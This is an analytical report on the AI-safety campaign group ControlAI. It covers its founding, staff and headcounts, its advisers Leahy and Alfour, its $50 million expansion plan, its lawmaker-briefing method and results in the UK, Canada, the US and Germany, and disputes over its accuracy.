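# ControlAI's staff, advisers and growth since 2023

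## What ControlAI is and how it grew

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Andrea Miotti founded it in London in October 2023 and still runs it. Its main offices are in London and Washington, D.C., and its staff also brief lawmakers in Canada and Germany.

ControlAI campaigns because of the risk of human extinction. Its home page as of August 2026, *Superintelligent AI*, defines superintelligent AI as "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". ControlAI holds that such a system could arrive before 2030 and that nobody has a method to contain or control one. It wants a worldwide ban because a system built in any country could kill people in all of them. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, an April 2026 funding appeal by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour,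 concedes in a note that some experts have ideas for building superintelligence safely, but argues that none of these ideas has broad expert support, while most experts can agree that a system nobody builds will not kill anyone.

ControlAI's demand is narrow: it does not oppose specialised AI for science or medicine, and it declines to support moratoriums on AI data centres, which it says do not address extinction risk. By September 2026, bills in the US and the UK sought a ban on superintelligent AI, as Perrigo (2026) reported for TIME in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Two weeks after that article, also in TIME, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act before "another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

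ControlAI works through two legal entities. In the UK it is a private company limited by guarantee, a common form for non-profits. It has no shareholders, and its members promise to pay a small fixed sum if it closes with debts. It is not a registered charity. In the US, ControlAI US Inc. is a 501(c)(4), the tax category for social welfare organisations, which may lobby far more freely than American charities can. However, donors cannot deduct their gifts from tax, which makes it harder for ControlAI to raise the tens of millions of dollars it hopes for.

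### From three campaigns to one

ControlAI initially worked on more than one subject, running three campaigns between October 2023 and the middle of 2024. Miotti and colleagues name one, against deepfakes (realistic but fabricated images, audio or video of real people), and still defend it as a sincere effort on a problem that needs legislation. The early work also reached beyond Britain. EDRi's *ControlAI is hiring for Policy Advisor*, a 2025 notice on the site of a European digital rights network, credits ControlAI with influence on policy in the EU, the UK and the US. ControlAI's *About Us*, an older team page, mentions draft bills for the UK and the US and several viral videos.

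Since the end of 2024, ControlAI has worked only on extinction risk. Miotti and colleagues say the change came from refining their thinking, and they cite the environmental movement as a warning. They think the movement accepted anyone with warm feelings about the environment, lost its focus, and ended up opposing nuclear power, which would have helped against climate change. ControlAI now considers it a failure if its staff spend time promoting concern about job losses, AI ethics or autonomous weapons.

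ControlAI gives two slightly different dates for when it began briefing UK lawmakers. Its job advertisement *Media Relations Officer* (2026) gives September 2024, while the page about its UK work gives November 2024. An assessment that lgonza of Torchbearer Community co-wrote in May 2026 gives December 2024. The assessment discloses that Torchbearer Community collaborates with ControlAI, that some ControlAI staff founded and belong to the group, and that ControlAI had the opportunity to comment on the draft before publication. A few early meetings before the mass cold outreach of December would explain the small differences between the dates.

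In March 2025 ControlAI published the strategy behind this work as the Direct Institutional Plan. Under the plan, staff design concrete policies against the development of superintelligence and of the technologies that lead to it. They also inform everyone relevant in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists and civil society, and ask each person to take a public position. With lawmakers the work follows a fixed sequence:

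1. a cold approach, usually to someone who has never heard of ControlAI
2. a briefing
3. a request to support the campaign statement
4. a public declaration by the lawmaker
5. action in parliament, such as a debate or an amendment

Miotti and colleagues compare this to a company's sales funnel. Progress at each step is measured by a number, so a new employee can take charge of one number and try to raise it. This helps ControlAI grow, because it can give the same routine to one person in a new country and see within months whether it works there.

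ControlAI began to expand abroad in 2025. Its *(US) Policy Advisor*, an advertisement for a post in Washington, was online by April 2025, and its US briefings started in the middle of that year. Connor Leahy, who led the London AI safety company Conjecture until 2026, now directs the American work. In Canada, according to lgonza, one staff member had been meeting lawmakers for about nine months by May 2026, so the meetings began in the summer of 2025. Andrea Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), wrote in a summary of ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* that it also had one staff member in Germany by March 2026, and promised a presence in all the other G7 countries.

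The American office grew more slowly than the early advertisement suggests. The older team page lists a US policy advisor, Max Hernandez-Zapata. But Miotti and colleagues say the US staff was about one person for most of the five months before April 2026, with a second joining in the final month. ControlAI's *(Senior) Policy Advisor* (2026), an advertisement from that May, still describes a Washington post as "one of our first hires in the United States".

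### Counting the staff

The dated headcounts begin in 2025, and they do not all count the same thing.

The oldest list is probably the one on the *About Us* page, which has nine names. One stored copy is dated May 2026, but the text must be older. Its description of ControlAI's work matches the Washington advertisement of April 2025 almost word for word, and Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI About Page*, a copy from 20 March 2026, already has rewritten text and new job titles for some of the same people. In March and April 2026, the team page listed twelve people.

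Neither roster is complete. Both omit Samuel Buteau, who testified to the Canadian Parliament and whom Miotti and colleagues call Canada Program Officer. They also omit Alex Amadori, a co-author of the funding appeal whom ControlAI elsewhere describes as staff. An organisation chooses whom to list on its team page, and the page may be out of date, so it can easily leave out recent hires and staff abroad.

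Total employee counts are better evidence. Andrea credits ControlAI's results from December 2024 to January 2026 to a team of fewer than 15 people, and lgonza gives 9 to 15 full-time employees over 2025 and early 2026. These figures fit the rosters fairly well if a few missing names are added. But they are not independent, since lgonza's data come from the impact report, ControlAI's website and its staff. Outside directories can be much less accurate. Built In's *ControlAI*, a page on a job site, put the number of employees at six in August 2026, half the number on ControlAI's own page in the spring.

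| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, probably 2025 | 9 | Names on the team page, Miotti included | ControlAI |
| December 2024 to January 2026 | Fewer than 15 | The team behind the reported results | Andrea |
| 2025 to early 2026 | 9 to 15 | Full-time employees | lgonza |
| March and April 2026 | 12 | Names on the team page | ControlAI |
| August 2026 | 6 | Employees in a job directory | Built In |

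Only part of the team briefs lawmakers. lgonza counts about three full-time staff briefing the UK Parliament, one in Canada and roughly 1.2 full-time equivalents in the US. Including the one person in Germany, about six people cover four countries. The rest of the team handles research, media, campaigns and operations.

### The $50 million plan

In their April 2026 appeal, Miotti and colleagues set out what ControlAI would do with $50 million a year. Much of the plan concerns hiring.

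The largest team would be about 18 full-time policy advocates working on the US Congress, enough in principle to meet every member within three to six months. About six more staff would approach legislators in a few high-priority states. ControlAI would more than triple its efforts in the UK and match its present UK effort in every other G7 country and at the EU institutions. Another $5 million would pay for one or two advocates in each of many more countries, including almost all of the G20. About six people would run the advertising, with a budget of about $16 million a year.

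The appeal gives no total headcount, but one can be roughly estimated. If the present UK effort means the three advocates in lgonza's count, the plan implies at least nine in the UK and about eighteen across Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the EU. Adding the American advocates and the advertising team brings the total close to sixty, at an organisation that had fewer than 15 people in 2025. Even at $200,000 each, sixty people would cost $12 million. Staff and advertising together would still leave a good part of the budget for work for which the appeal gives no staff numbers, such as policy research, local supporters' groups and outreach to journalists and other public figures. The appeal calls the $50 million a very rough estimate and says the real figure could be anywhere between $30 million and $80 million.

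At this level, most of the extra money would go on more staff, and pay would rise slightly. Public awareness staff would earn $100,000 to $200,000 and principal staff about $350,000. At ten times the budget, ControlAI would have about 20 people on advertising, each earning $200,000 to $400,000, and double or triple the number of US policy staff. The 2025 notice for a UK policy advisor offered £55,000 to £85,000, and the Washington advertisement of May 2026 offered $90,000 to $160,000.

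What would the money buy? Miotti and colleagues put the chance of an international ban at about 10% with $50 million a year, and at about 30% with $500 million. They admit in a note that the probabilities come "mostly by gut feeling". The same note lists the barriers they had in mind:

- ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while it grows very fast.
- The low-end estimates in the plan hold, for example those for how many people an advertising dollar reaches.
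- The approach works at this scale, and the money keeps coming if a ban takes more than a year.
- Extinction risk becomes one of the ten most salient issues in the US and in two or three other major countries.
- Governments that champion a ban act on a correct understanding of the risk.
- A ban follows that includes the US and China, or a coalition forms that is strong enough to deter those who stay out.

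An estimate that depends on six conditions in a row is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each. If each had a 68% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be about 10%. At 50% each it would be under 2%, and at 80% about 26%. The appeal gives readers no basis for choosing between these figures.

Several readers objected on this point. One asked for a forecasting record, such as past annual reports with predictions that had come true, and complained that the text gave no argument for the 10% chance advertised in the original title. That reader thought the rest of the plan reasonable. Another defended gut-level probabilities as an ordinary way to state confidence. The authors changed the title and explained that two of them had guessed separately and had both landed near 10% and 30%. One had tried to multiply the odds of passing each barrier, but gave up because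 adding more barriers always lowers the answer. That is a fair worry about such calculations, but it is not a reason to choose 10% over 1%. The staffing figures are better supported because they depend on salaries and on the number of meetings one advocate can hold.

Other readers thought warnings might backfire. They argued that earlier warnings about AI had prompted ambitious people to found OpenAI and Anthropic, and that governments that learn how powerful AI could become may also race to build it. The reply was that those founders had acted as entrepreneurs and researchers usually do, whereas many people take part in a democracy's decisions, which favours caution once they understand the risk. One critic still objected that politicians seek power and AI offers it. The disagreement is over whether officials will come to see superintelligence as a weapon they could hold or as something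 that would escape their control. ControlAI's briefings aim to persuade them of the second.

Another disagreement was about where to hire. One reader wanted at least 90% of the growth in the US and called a ban led by other countries very unlikely. Miotti agreed that the US would get the largest increase in policy staff and 60% of the advertising money, but argued that two or three highly motivated middle powers could start a process that the US later takes over.

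### Funding and hiring since the plan

Little is publicly known about who funds ControlAI. Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI*, an online reference entry last updated in February 2026, lists no disclosed major funders and a £1 million fundraising round around the turn of the year. The entry is partly machine-written, so the figure needs confirmation from another source. If it is right, the April plan asked for dozens of times as much. ControlAI seeks money from philanthropic institutions and from individuals who can give $100,000 or more, and in April 2026 it was not set up to take smaller donations. A reader suggested that a mass movement should seek hundreds of thousands of people giving $10 or $20 a month, for legitimacy as well as money.

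The hiring that ControlAI has advertised in 2026 is on a much smaller scale than the plan. In February it sought a media relations officer in London at £60,000 to £80,000, and in April ControlAI's *(UK) Policy Advisor* offered a post briefing parliamentarians in Westminster. The May advertisement for Washington allowed for more than one policy advisor, with a focus on Republican members of Congress and the national security community. By July, ControlAI's *Exceptional Talent, United States* was inviting applications for jobs designed around the candidate, at $100,000 to $180,000 or more. It described the Washington staff as a "small, scrappy" team, most of whom had not been based in the city before they joined. ControlAI's *Exceptional Talent, Global*, a similar but undated open listing for London, mentions a "growing team" but does not give its size. It uses the term "runaway machine intelligence"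 for the danger instead of superintelligence.

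## The founder and the advisers

Andrea Miotti, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour do much of ControlAI's public writing and speaking. All three worked at Conjecture. Miotti runs ControlAI, Leahy was an adviser until he joined the staff in 2026, and Alfour is still an adviser.

### Andrea Miotti

Miotti worked on AI policy at Conjecture before he founded ControlAI. In 2023 he wrote an op-ed for TIME arguing that preventing extinction from AI would require strong international coordination. He has since moved from calling for coordination to calling for a prohibition on superintelligent AI. He called for a global movement to prohibit it in a TIME op-ed in October 2025, and made the same demand directly to governments in September 2026.

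In March 2026 he testified on extinction risk to the Canadian House of Commons committee on access to information, privacy and ethics. Leahy and Alfour had spoken to the same committee in December 2025, and Leahy testified to the Canadian Senate's committee on transport and communications in April 2026.

As chief executive, Miotti is responsible for ControlAI's strategy, and he often defends it in online discussions. When one reader asked what ControlAI would do if it won, Miotti answered that a ban would need permanent enforcement and new institutions, but that ControlAI could close. He left open whether people should one day try to build superintelligence safely, under much better institutions than exist now, but he thinks any attempt would need a global ban first. The campaign's short messages can give the wrong impression that he rules out superintelligence forever.

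The same reader also worried that the coalition behind a ban might go on to ban other technologies. Miotti agreed that this could happen and called it a bad outcome, though better than extinction. He gave it as one reason for keeping ControlAI's message so narrow. His own later priorities would include extending the human lifespan, which suggests he does not oppose technology in general.

He was less convincing on how the AI industry would respond to a richer ControlAI. He expects companies to lobby harder as they get closer to superintelligence, whatever ControlAI's budget. As evidence he cited nearly $130 million paid to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work in 2025, and a political fund backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that was raising more than $125 million to oppose candidates who favour regulation. Spending on this scale means the industry can easily afford to fight ControlAI, and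 his evidence doesn't rule out that it would do so if ControlAI became much larger.

### Connor Leahy

Leahy first became known for building AI models and giving them away. In 2019, he tried to reproduce OpenAI's language model GPT-2 from his student dormitory room. In July 2020, he and two others, Sid Black and Leo Gao, founded EleutherAI, an online research community that set out to replicate GPT-2's much larger successor, GPT-3. Its GPT-J model, released in June 2021, was the largest open GPT-3-style model at the time. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy*, a profile for the press, calls him EleutherAI's founder and credits the group with the first open-source large language models. It would be more accurate to call him one of three founders and the models some of the first.

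EleutherAI wanted safety researchers to have large models to study. Critics later argued that the group also sped up the AI race, partly because the image-generation company Stability AI recruited many of its first staff from EleutherAI's online community. This history is awkward for someone who now campaigns for a ban, but EleutherAI's models were far weaker than anything ControlAI wants to prohibit.

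Leahy, Black and Alfour then founded Conjecture, which they announced in the spring of 2022. The for-profit company did safety research and developed products, such as a transcription tool. It raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, and had at least 22 employees by 2023.

While running Conjecture, Leahy became a public campaigner. In 2023 he signed the open letter asking AI companies to pause the largest training runs for six months, and the one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That November he attended the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park. He was already working with ControlAI, which ran a campaign around the summit.

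Leahy's formal role changed in March 2026. He announced in a retrospective on Conjecture that the company was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI as US Director. Miotti confirmed soon afterwards that Leahy had moved to Washington and was leading the American work. ControlAI's profile gives his title as "US Executive Director". Most pages that call him an adviser predate the change.

Besides directing an office, he is one of the campaign's main public voices. In the profile, ControlAI offers him to broadcasters as someone who can explain AI to a general audience, lists his appearances on Fox News, CNN and the BBC, and suggests questions he could answer on air. It also says he has briefed the governments of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and Singapore.

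ControlAI does not claim that Leahy co-founded it. Its profile of him names two organisations that he founded, EleutherAI and Conjecture, but gives only his present job at ControlAI. Miotti describes himself as "Founder and CEO" and mentions no co-founder. Torchbearer Community's *Coordination takes a team*, a page about a citizens' group that Leahy and Alfour started, says that Alfour "helped Andrea found ControlAI" but does not connect Leahy with the founding.

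A critic wrote more loosely in 2023 that people from Conjecture had launched ControlAI and were running it. That fits the other accounts if Miotti was the founder and his colleagues helped, and it may explain why people think Leahy was a co-founder. Miotti is the only person these accounts name as founder, and there is better evidence that Alfour helped him than that Leahy did.

### Gabriel Alfour

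Alfour trained in theoretical computer science. After university he developed a programming language and started a software consultancy. He later ran Marigold, a firm of more than 30 people that worked on the infrastructure of the Tezos cryptocurrency. Among Conjecture's co-founders, he had the most experience running a growing technical company.

ControlAI does not publish a job description for its advisers, but judging by what he has done, Alfour is far more involved than most advisers. He co-wrote the $50 million plan with Miotti and Alex Amadori, testified in Canada and defended ControlAI's record in long arguments online. He also uses "we" when writing about ControlAI's work, including its early campaigns.

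He also wrote *The Compendium*, published in October 2024, with Leahy, Miotti, Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi. *The Compendium* runs to more than 100 pages and explains where they think the risk of extinction comes from and why they expect current AI development to lead to it. They wanted to put the main arguments in one place, and they kept updating it after publication. In the same month, Miotti published *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan that proposes what governments should do.

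Alfour's other theme is honesty. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Leahy and Alfour attacked people in AI safety who hide how worried they are to look moderate. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (February 2026), Alfour wrote that policy experts had warned ControlAI against raising extinction with politicians because the idea was too far outside what politicians could accept, and that lawmakers' support for the campaign had proved the experts wrong. In the discussion that followed, he said many people would consider it dishonest to believe in extinction risk, work in AI policy and not make that belief abundantly clear.

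### Lord Browne and the other endorsers

Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, was the UK's Defence Secretary from 2006 to 2008. ControlAI's home page lists him under "Endorsements for our Campaign", with Mary Robinson, the former President of Ireland, and Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI risk. There is no known public record of Browne advising ControlAI, so he is best counted as an endorser rather than an adviser. He also sits in the House of Lords, so he is one of the lawmakers ControlAI tries to persuade.

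Robinson and Browne endorse the campaign in different terms. Robinson praises ControlAI for informing policymakers and says an international agreement is needed. Browne's statement mentions neither ControlAI nor a ban. He warns that superintelligent AI could bring catastrophic or even existential risks, and concludes that "control must come first". Browne may well favour a ban, but someone could agree with his whole statement and still support building superintelligence once a method of control exists.

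A board normally governs an organisation; advisers and endorsers do not. ControlAI does not appear to list a board publicly. As a British company, it must register its directors, and anyone can look up their names. But a registered director may be an insider, even the chief executive whom a board is supposed to supervise. A donor considering a gift of $100,000 or more would have good reason to ask who can overrule Miotti.

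### Conjecture, ControlAI and Torchbearer Community

Leahy and Alfour also link Conjecture and ControlAI to Torchbearer Community, which they launched in 2025. It brings together volunteers from several countries to press for laws on existential risk from AI. Torchbearer Community says its founders wanted legislators to hear from ordinary citizens as well as technical experts. It plans to take up other urgent issues later, which ControlAI has decided not to do.

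The people involved have not hidden these links. In late 2024 a co-author of *The Compendium*, writing on Conjecture's behalf, called ControlAI "our sister org". Torchbearer Community names its founders, and lgonza disclosed the connection in an assessment of ControlAI written from inside the group.

The overlap matters most when one of these organisations vouches for another. lgonza's staff figures may be accurate, but they come from a group founded by ControlAI's US director and one of its advisers. Agreement between the three organisations should count as roughly one opinion.

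People who agree about a danger often start several organisations to deal with different parts of it, so shared founders do not prove that the organisations share finances or that one gives orders to another.

Until 2026 Leahy ran Conjecture, a venture-backed AI company, while advising ControlAI, which campaigned for restrictions on much larger AI companies. A sceptic could ask whether Conjecture stood to gain. The conflict of interest was probably small, because Conjecture was not competing to build the most powerful models, and a ban on superintelligence would have limited its own future too. Conjecture is now winding down, so the concern is mostly historical.

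### The dispute over candour

ControlAI's leaders have told others in AI safety to be honest about extinction risk, and critics have questioned whether they are honest about it themselves. In 2026 a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, accused them of being "quite consistently deceptive" and of "strategic conflation" of extinction risk with other issues. Miotti quoted the accusation in his reply without naming its author. He named Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as a critic in the same discussion, and said Habryka had made vague accusations against ControlAI for years.

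Some of the earlier accusations were quite specific. In 2023 ControlAI campaigned against responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable. A critic, who disclosed working for an organisation funded by the large AI safety donor Open Philanthropy, compared the campaign's claims with the originals:

- A banner on ControlAI's X account had Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, giving a one in four chance that AI causes human extinction. Amodei had actually put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%. ControlAI used the top of his range and turned a catastrophe into extinction.
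- ControlAI wrote that companies could drop their safety commitments if a rival might beat them. Anthropic's policy allowed a loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

The critic took no side on the policies themselves and thought Conjecture's people had good intentions. These examples are the strongest in the dispute because anyone can compare the two versions. A separate critique of Conjecture from the same year accused Leahy of telling different audiences what they wanted to hear, but it relied partly on confidential sources, so outsiders cannot check it.

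Habryka mainly objected to the deepfake campaign. In the discussion of Alfour's 2026 essay, he called the campaign misleading and said it used cherry-picked statistics that made deepfakes look like a much bigger problem than they are. He guessed that ControlAI had run the campaign in bad faith, as a way to slow AI down. Alfour replied that deepfakes make fraud and non-consensual pornography much easier, that a separate report gave the full arguments, and that Habryka had never sent him a case against the policy.

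Miotti answered the 2026 accusation with a list of occasions on which ControlAI's leaders had spoken publicly about extinction:

- **2023:** Leahy at the House of Lords (September) and in a Cambridge Union debate (October)
- **2024:** *The Compendium* and *A Narrow Path* (both October)
- **2025:** Miotti's TIME op-ed (October), and Leahy and Alfour's testimony in Canada (December)
- **2026:** further Canadian testimony by Miotti (March) and Leahy (April), then Leahy on Al Jazeera, Miotti on BBC News and an op-ed by Miotti in The Spectator (all May)

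He added that more than 130 lawmakers publicly support campaigns that explicitly mention extinction risk, and asked his critics for links to whatever they thought was wrong.

The list refutes any charge that ControlAI's leaders hide their concern about extinction. Even the disputed Amodei banner supports Miotti here, because it put extinction at the front of one of ControlAI's first campaigns. The list's gap between October 2023 and October 2024, which includes the deepfake campaign, is little evidence of hiding, because the list also has no entries for most of the following year, when ControlAI worked only on extinction risk.

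The list does not show why ControlAI campaigned on deepfakes. Miotti and colleagues call the campaign sincere. Alfour adds a less flattering reason in his essay: ControlAI began with short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise", and talked about extinction "but also many other things". He gives this as an example of a habit he criticises in others. Leahy had also openly connected deepfakes with extinction. A TIME headline from early 2024 summed up his view as regulating deepfakes first to stop AI from killing people. Habryka was probably right that the campaign had a purpose beyond deepfakes, but it is hard to call that purpose secret when Leahy was discussing it in a national magazine.

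A record of speaking about extinction also doesn't answer complaints about accuracy, one of which is recent. *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, a 2026 post on Miotti's LessWrong account, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of avoiding a television question about losing control of AI. A reader checked the interview and found that Clark had ended his answer by asking how to keep control of huge numbers of AI scientists. The post also quoted Clark's promise to keep building the technology but left out his later remark that he had a gas pedal and no brake, and might one day want a brake. The same reader agreed with the post's main point, that Anthropic had not called for a pause.

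## The staff who brief lawmakers

Miotti, Leahy and Alfour testify at hearings and speak to the media, but a few lesser-known employees hold most of ControlAI's meetings with lawmakers. In the UK they include Leticia García Martínez and Mayank Adlakha. Samuel Buteau leads the work in Canada, Benjamin Balde works in Germany, and Max Hernandez-Zapata has been a policy advisor in the US. Mathias Bonde is Head of Advocacy.

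Reporting lines have changed as the team has grown. The UK policy advisor job that ControlAI advertised in March 2025 reported to the Head of Advocacy, while a similar one advertised in April 2026 reports to a UK Parliamentary Lead. New advisors in Washington report to Leahy, who was probably the unnamed second employee who joined the American staff that spring.

### From cold email to parliament

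García Martínez describes her briefing routine in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, she briefed more than 70 members of the UK Parliament and of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

She first looked for parliamentarians interested in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. Cold outreach worked better than she had expected. MPs usually have three to five staff, who mostly deal with constituents' problems, and some peers have none, so few offices have anyone with time to study AI. Many parliamentarians were glad of a 45-minute explanation. She wrote again to those who did not reply, and she reports that nobody was angry and some thanked her. At the end of a meeting, she tries to ask for an introduction to a colleague.

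Two ControlAI employees led most of the briefings. García Martínez starts with the 2023 statement on extinction, which Leahy also signed, and lets the parliamentarian read the list of signatories, which includes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If she opened with the bare claim that AI could cause human extinction, the listener would ask her to prove it, and she does not think a policy advisor has the authority to do that alone. She then explains that the signatories are worried because companies train AI systems on data instead of programming them line by line, so even the developers do not really understand how the systems work. She also brings opinion polls and press articles, and compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before the public uses them.

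The list of names supports only part of ControlAI's case. The signatories agreed that the risk deserves priority, but their statement did not call for a ban. Some of them run the companies that ControlAI wants to stop.

Some parliamentarians suspect that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez answers that independent scientists have given the same warning and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. One parliamentarian told her team that a company's board would stop an unacceptable system, and García Martínez suggests asking in reply whether boards always prevent harm. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. She thinks this view is fairly common, and that people who have been unimpressed by AI find it hard to imagine what more powerful systems could do.

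Parliamentarians are usually polite, so she pays more attention to what they do after a meeting than to their compliments. Her main test is whether they support the campaign statement. The British version, which does not mention a ban, cites the warnings from experts and company heads, says superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

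ControlAI later added public declarations by lawmakers as a harder target. Miotti and colleagues count speeches, articles, major interviews and similar statements in which a lawmaker explicitly mentions AI extinction risk or preventing superintelligence, but only if ControlAI had already briefed that lawmaker. The briefing did not necessarily cause the declaration.

The figures below come from lgonza, except for the number of declarations, which comes from Miotti and colleagues.

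| Step | What ControlAI can count | UK result |
|---|---|---|
| Cold approach | Approaches that lead to a meeting | No known figure |
| Briefing | Meetings | More than 160 by May 2026 |
| Campaign statement | Supporters, and the share of briefed lawmakers who sign | 125 supporters and 48.5% by May 2026 |
| Public declaration | Declarations after a briefing | 21 by April 2026 |
| Action in parliament | Debates and amendments | Two Lords debates and one amendment by May 2026 |

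According to Andrea, ControlAI began by approaching all UK lawmakers cold. The UK's legislatures have roughly 1,700 members, so about one in ten may have agreed to meet, though the actual rate is unknown.

The 48.5% conversion rate excludes politicians who signed by email or before their meeting started. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so briefings probably didn't persuade the other 47 or so supporters to sign. lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures directly to emails from constituents. Briefings are therefore the largest source of support.

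The rate has also risen since May 2025, when García Martínez put it at one in three. If she and lgonza counted the same way, about 60% of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed after that date later signed. A better pitch and a longer list of existing supporters could both explain the rise. It could also be partly because some of the lawmakers she had briefed by May signed months later.

### Meetings and staff in each country

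Samuel Buteau, posting as Ishual (2026), reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* that he has given more than 200 briefings of at least 30 minutes since his first meeting in July 2025. By late November 2026 he had briefed more than 135 Canadian lawmakers, including over 100 MPs, nearly a third of the House of Commons.

Dividing each total by staff-months gives a rough measure of pace. A staff-month is one person working full time for one month.

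| Country | Staff | Period | Total | Per staff-month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | About 3 | 16 months | 160+ meetings | 3.3 meetings | lgonza |
| Canada | 1 | About half a year | 89 lawmakers | 15 lawmakers | Miotti and colleagues |
| Canada | 1 | July 2025 to November 2026 | 200+ briefings | 12 briefings | Ishual |
| US | About 1 | 5 months | 18 members of Congress, 90+ offices | 18 offices | Miotti and colleagues |
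| US | About 1.2 | 9 months | 18 members of Congress, 90+ offices | 8 offices | lgonza |

Buteau's pace looks about four times that of the British team, but the figures are not strictly comparable. Most of García Martínez's meetings involved two staff members. If every British meeting did, the UK figure would be nearly seven attendances per staff-month, still only about half of Buteau's. The British staff also had to keep in touch with more than 100 supporters and work on debates and an amendment. Buteau could begin by telling Canadians that dozens of British lawmakers had already signed, while the UK team had started with no supporters. The Canadian totals also mix counts of lawmakers and briefings, which can differ because several lawmakers may attend the same briefing and some may be briefed more than once.

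An outside record supports the Canadian figures. According to ControlAI's page about its work in Canada, Buteau briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026. Lobbied's *Samuel Buteau*, a web page of his contacts with Canadian officeholders, lists 27 people for that month, plus three unnamed entries. Some of the 27 may be staff, but the total is close to ControlAI's. The same page lists 114 communications in the year to August 2026 under ControlAI's legal name, Secure Future Research Ltd.

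Miotti and colleagues' figures imply a faster pace in both newer countries than other accounts do. They say Buteau briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, but he started in July 2025 and they were writing in April 2026. Andrea put the combined total for Canada and Germany at about 50 in January 2026, so Buteau probably needed at least seven months to reach 89, which would bring his early pace close to 12 a month. For the US, Miotti and colleagues give the same totals as lgonza, but over five months instead of nine. ControlAI dates its first American briefings to the middle of 2025, which supports the nine-month period, though there may have been few meetings before the winter. Eight offices per staff-month is the safer figure for planning.

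Less is known about the briefings in Germany. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 100 lawmakers in Canada and Germany combined. Buteau must have briefed most of them, so Balde's total was probably still small.

British support grew fastest in 2025. *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025) reported that ControlAI had just over 25 supporters that March and passed 100 in December. The total reached 125 in May 2026 but barely moved over the summer, and ControlAI's home page still gave it as "125+" in August. The most receptive lawmakers may already have signed, or the staff may have turned to harder requests. Across all four countries, the number of lawmakers briefed rose from 279 in March to more than 400 in August.

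The number of Canadian supporters passed 40 in November. The statement they support, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, goes further than the British one. It calls for Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. One MP, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a party with about 20 seats. If ControlAI counts each of them as a supporter, Buteau has persuaded far fewer than 40 people individually.

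### Can new hires repeat the results?

Miotti and colleagues argue that ControlAI's measured targets allow it to rely on recent graduates instead of rare talent, and they credit the results so far to "remarkably junior staff".

In its UK advertisement of March 2025, ControlAI described the ideal candidate as having a degree in a relevant field and at least two years' experience in parliament, the civil service, a think tank or public affairs. It dropped both criteria in the 2026 version, which listed knowledge of Westminster as desirable and experience with AI as unnecessary. ControlAI instead wanted organised, persistent people who would keep to the team's agreed messages. The salary was £60,000 to £80,000, a slightly narrower range than before. Applicants completed a take-home task and two interviews.

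ControlAI's *Policy Advisor / Senior Policy Advisor* listing for Washington was open to people early in their careers, with most starting in the lower half of the pay range. But it also asked for credibility with Republicans and called military or national security experience a strong plus. Few new graduates would have either, so ControlAI seems to think background matters more in Washington than in London.

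Canada shows that a newcomer to politics can get meetings, but it is weak evidence about the people ControlAI now wants to hire. Miotti and colleagues call it the best proof that the method can spread, because one person with no policy experience achieved so much there. That person, Buteau, had worked in AI research for more than ten years and had been a senior AI safety scientist at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, where he worked directly with Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn about extinction. A politician would probably listen to him more readily than to a recent graduate. The British results are a better test, because García Martínez built much of the early support there without a scientist's credentials. She says she lacks Buteau's kind of authority and relies on the names of people like Bengio.

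One reader of the funding appeal asked Miotti how the third, fourth and fifth American hires would do. He expected them to be at least as effective as the current staff had been after the same time in the job. He argued that new hires start with a tested briefing and a list of supporters, and that every signature makes the next lawmaker, even in another country, a little easier to persuade. He saw ordinary hiring and training as the main risk.

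The rise in the British conversion rate fits his argument, but he did not discuss whether the remaining lawmakers might be harder to reach. The first few employees can meet the most willing lawmakers, while later ones must also win over those who ignored the earlier emails.

Under the plan for Congress, 18 advocates would each need to meet about five new members a month to reach all 535 in six months, or about ten a month to finish in three. The present American staff averaged between 1.7 and 3.6 each a month, depending on which account of the period is right. They also briefed more than 90 offices and might have met more members by seeing fewer aides, but members decide for themselves whether to attend.

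### The comparison with eight other campaigns

In May 2026 lgonza compared ControlAI's British campaign with eight others, including Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, and the People's Pledge, which called for a referendum on EU membership. The comparison covers how many politicians signed, how long it took, how many staff worked on each campaign and what advantages each started with. lgonza concludes that ControlAI's campaign is among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics, and that more money for it would be very well spent.

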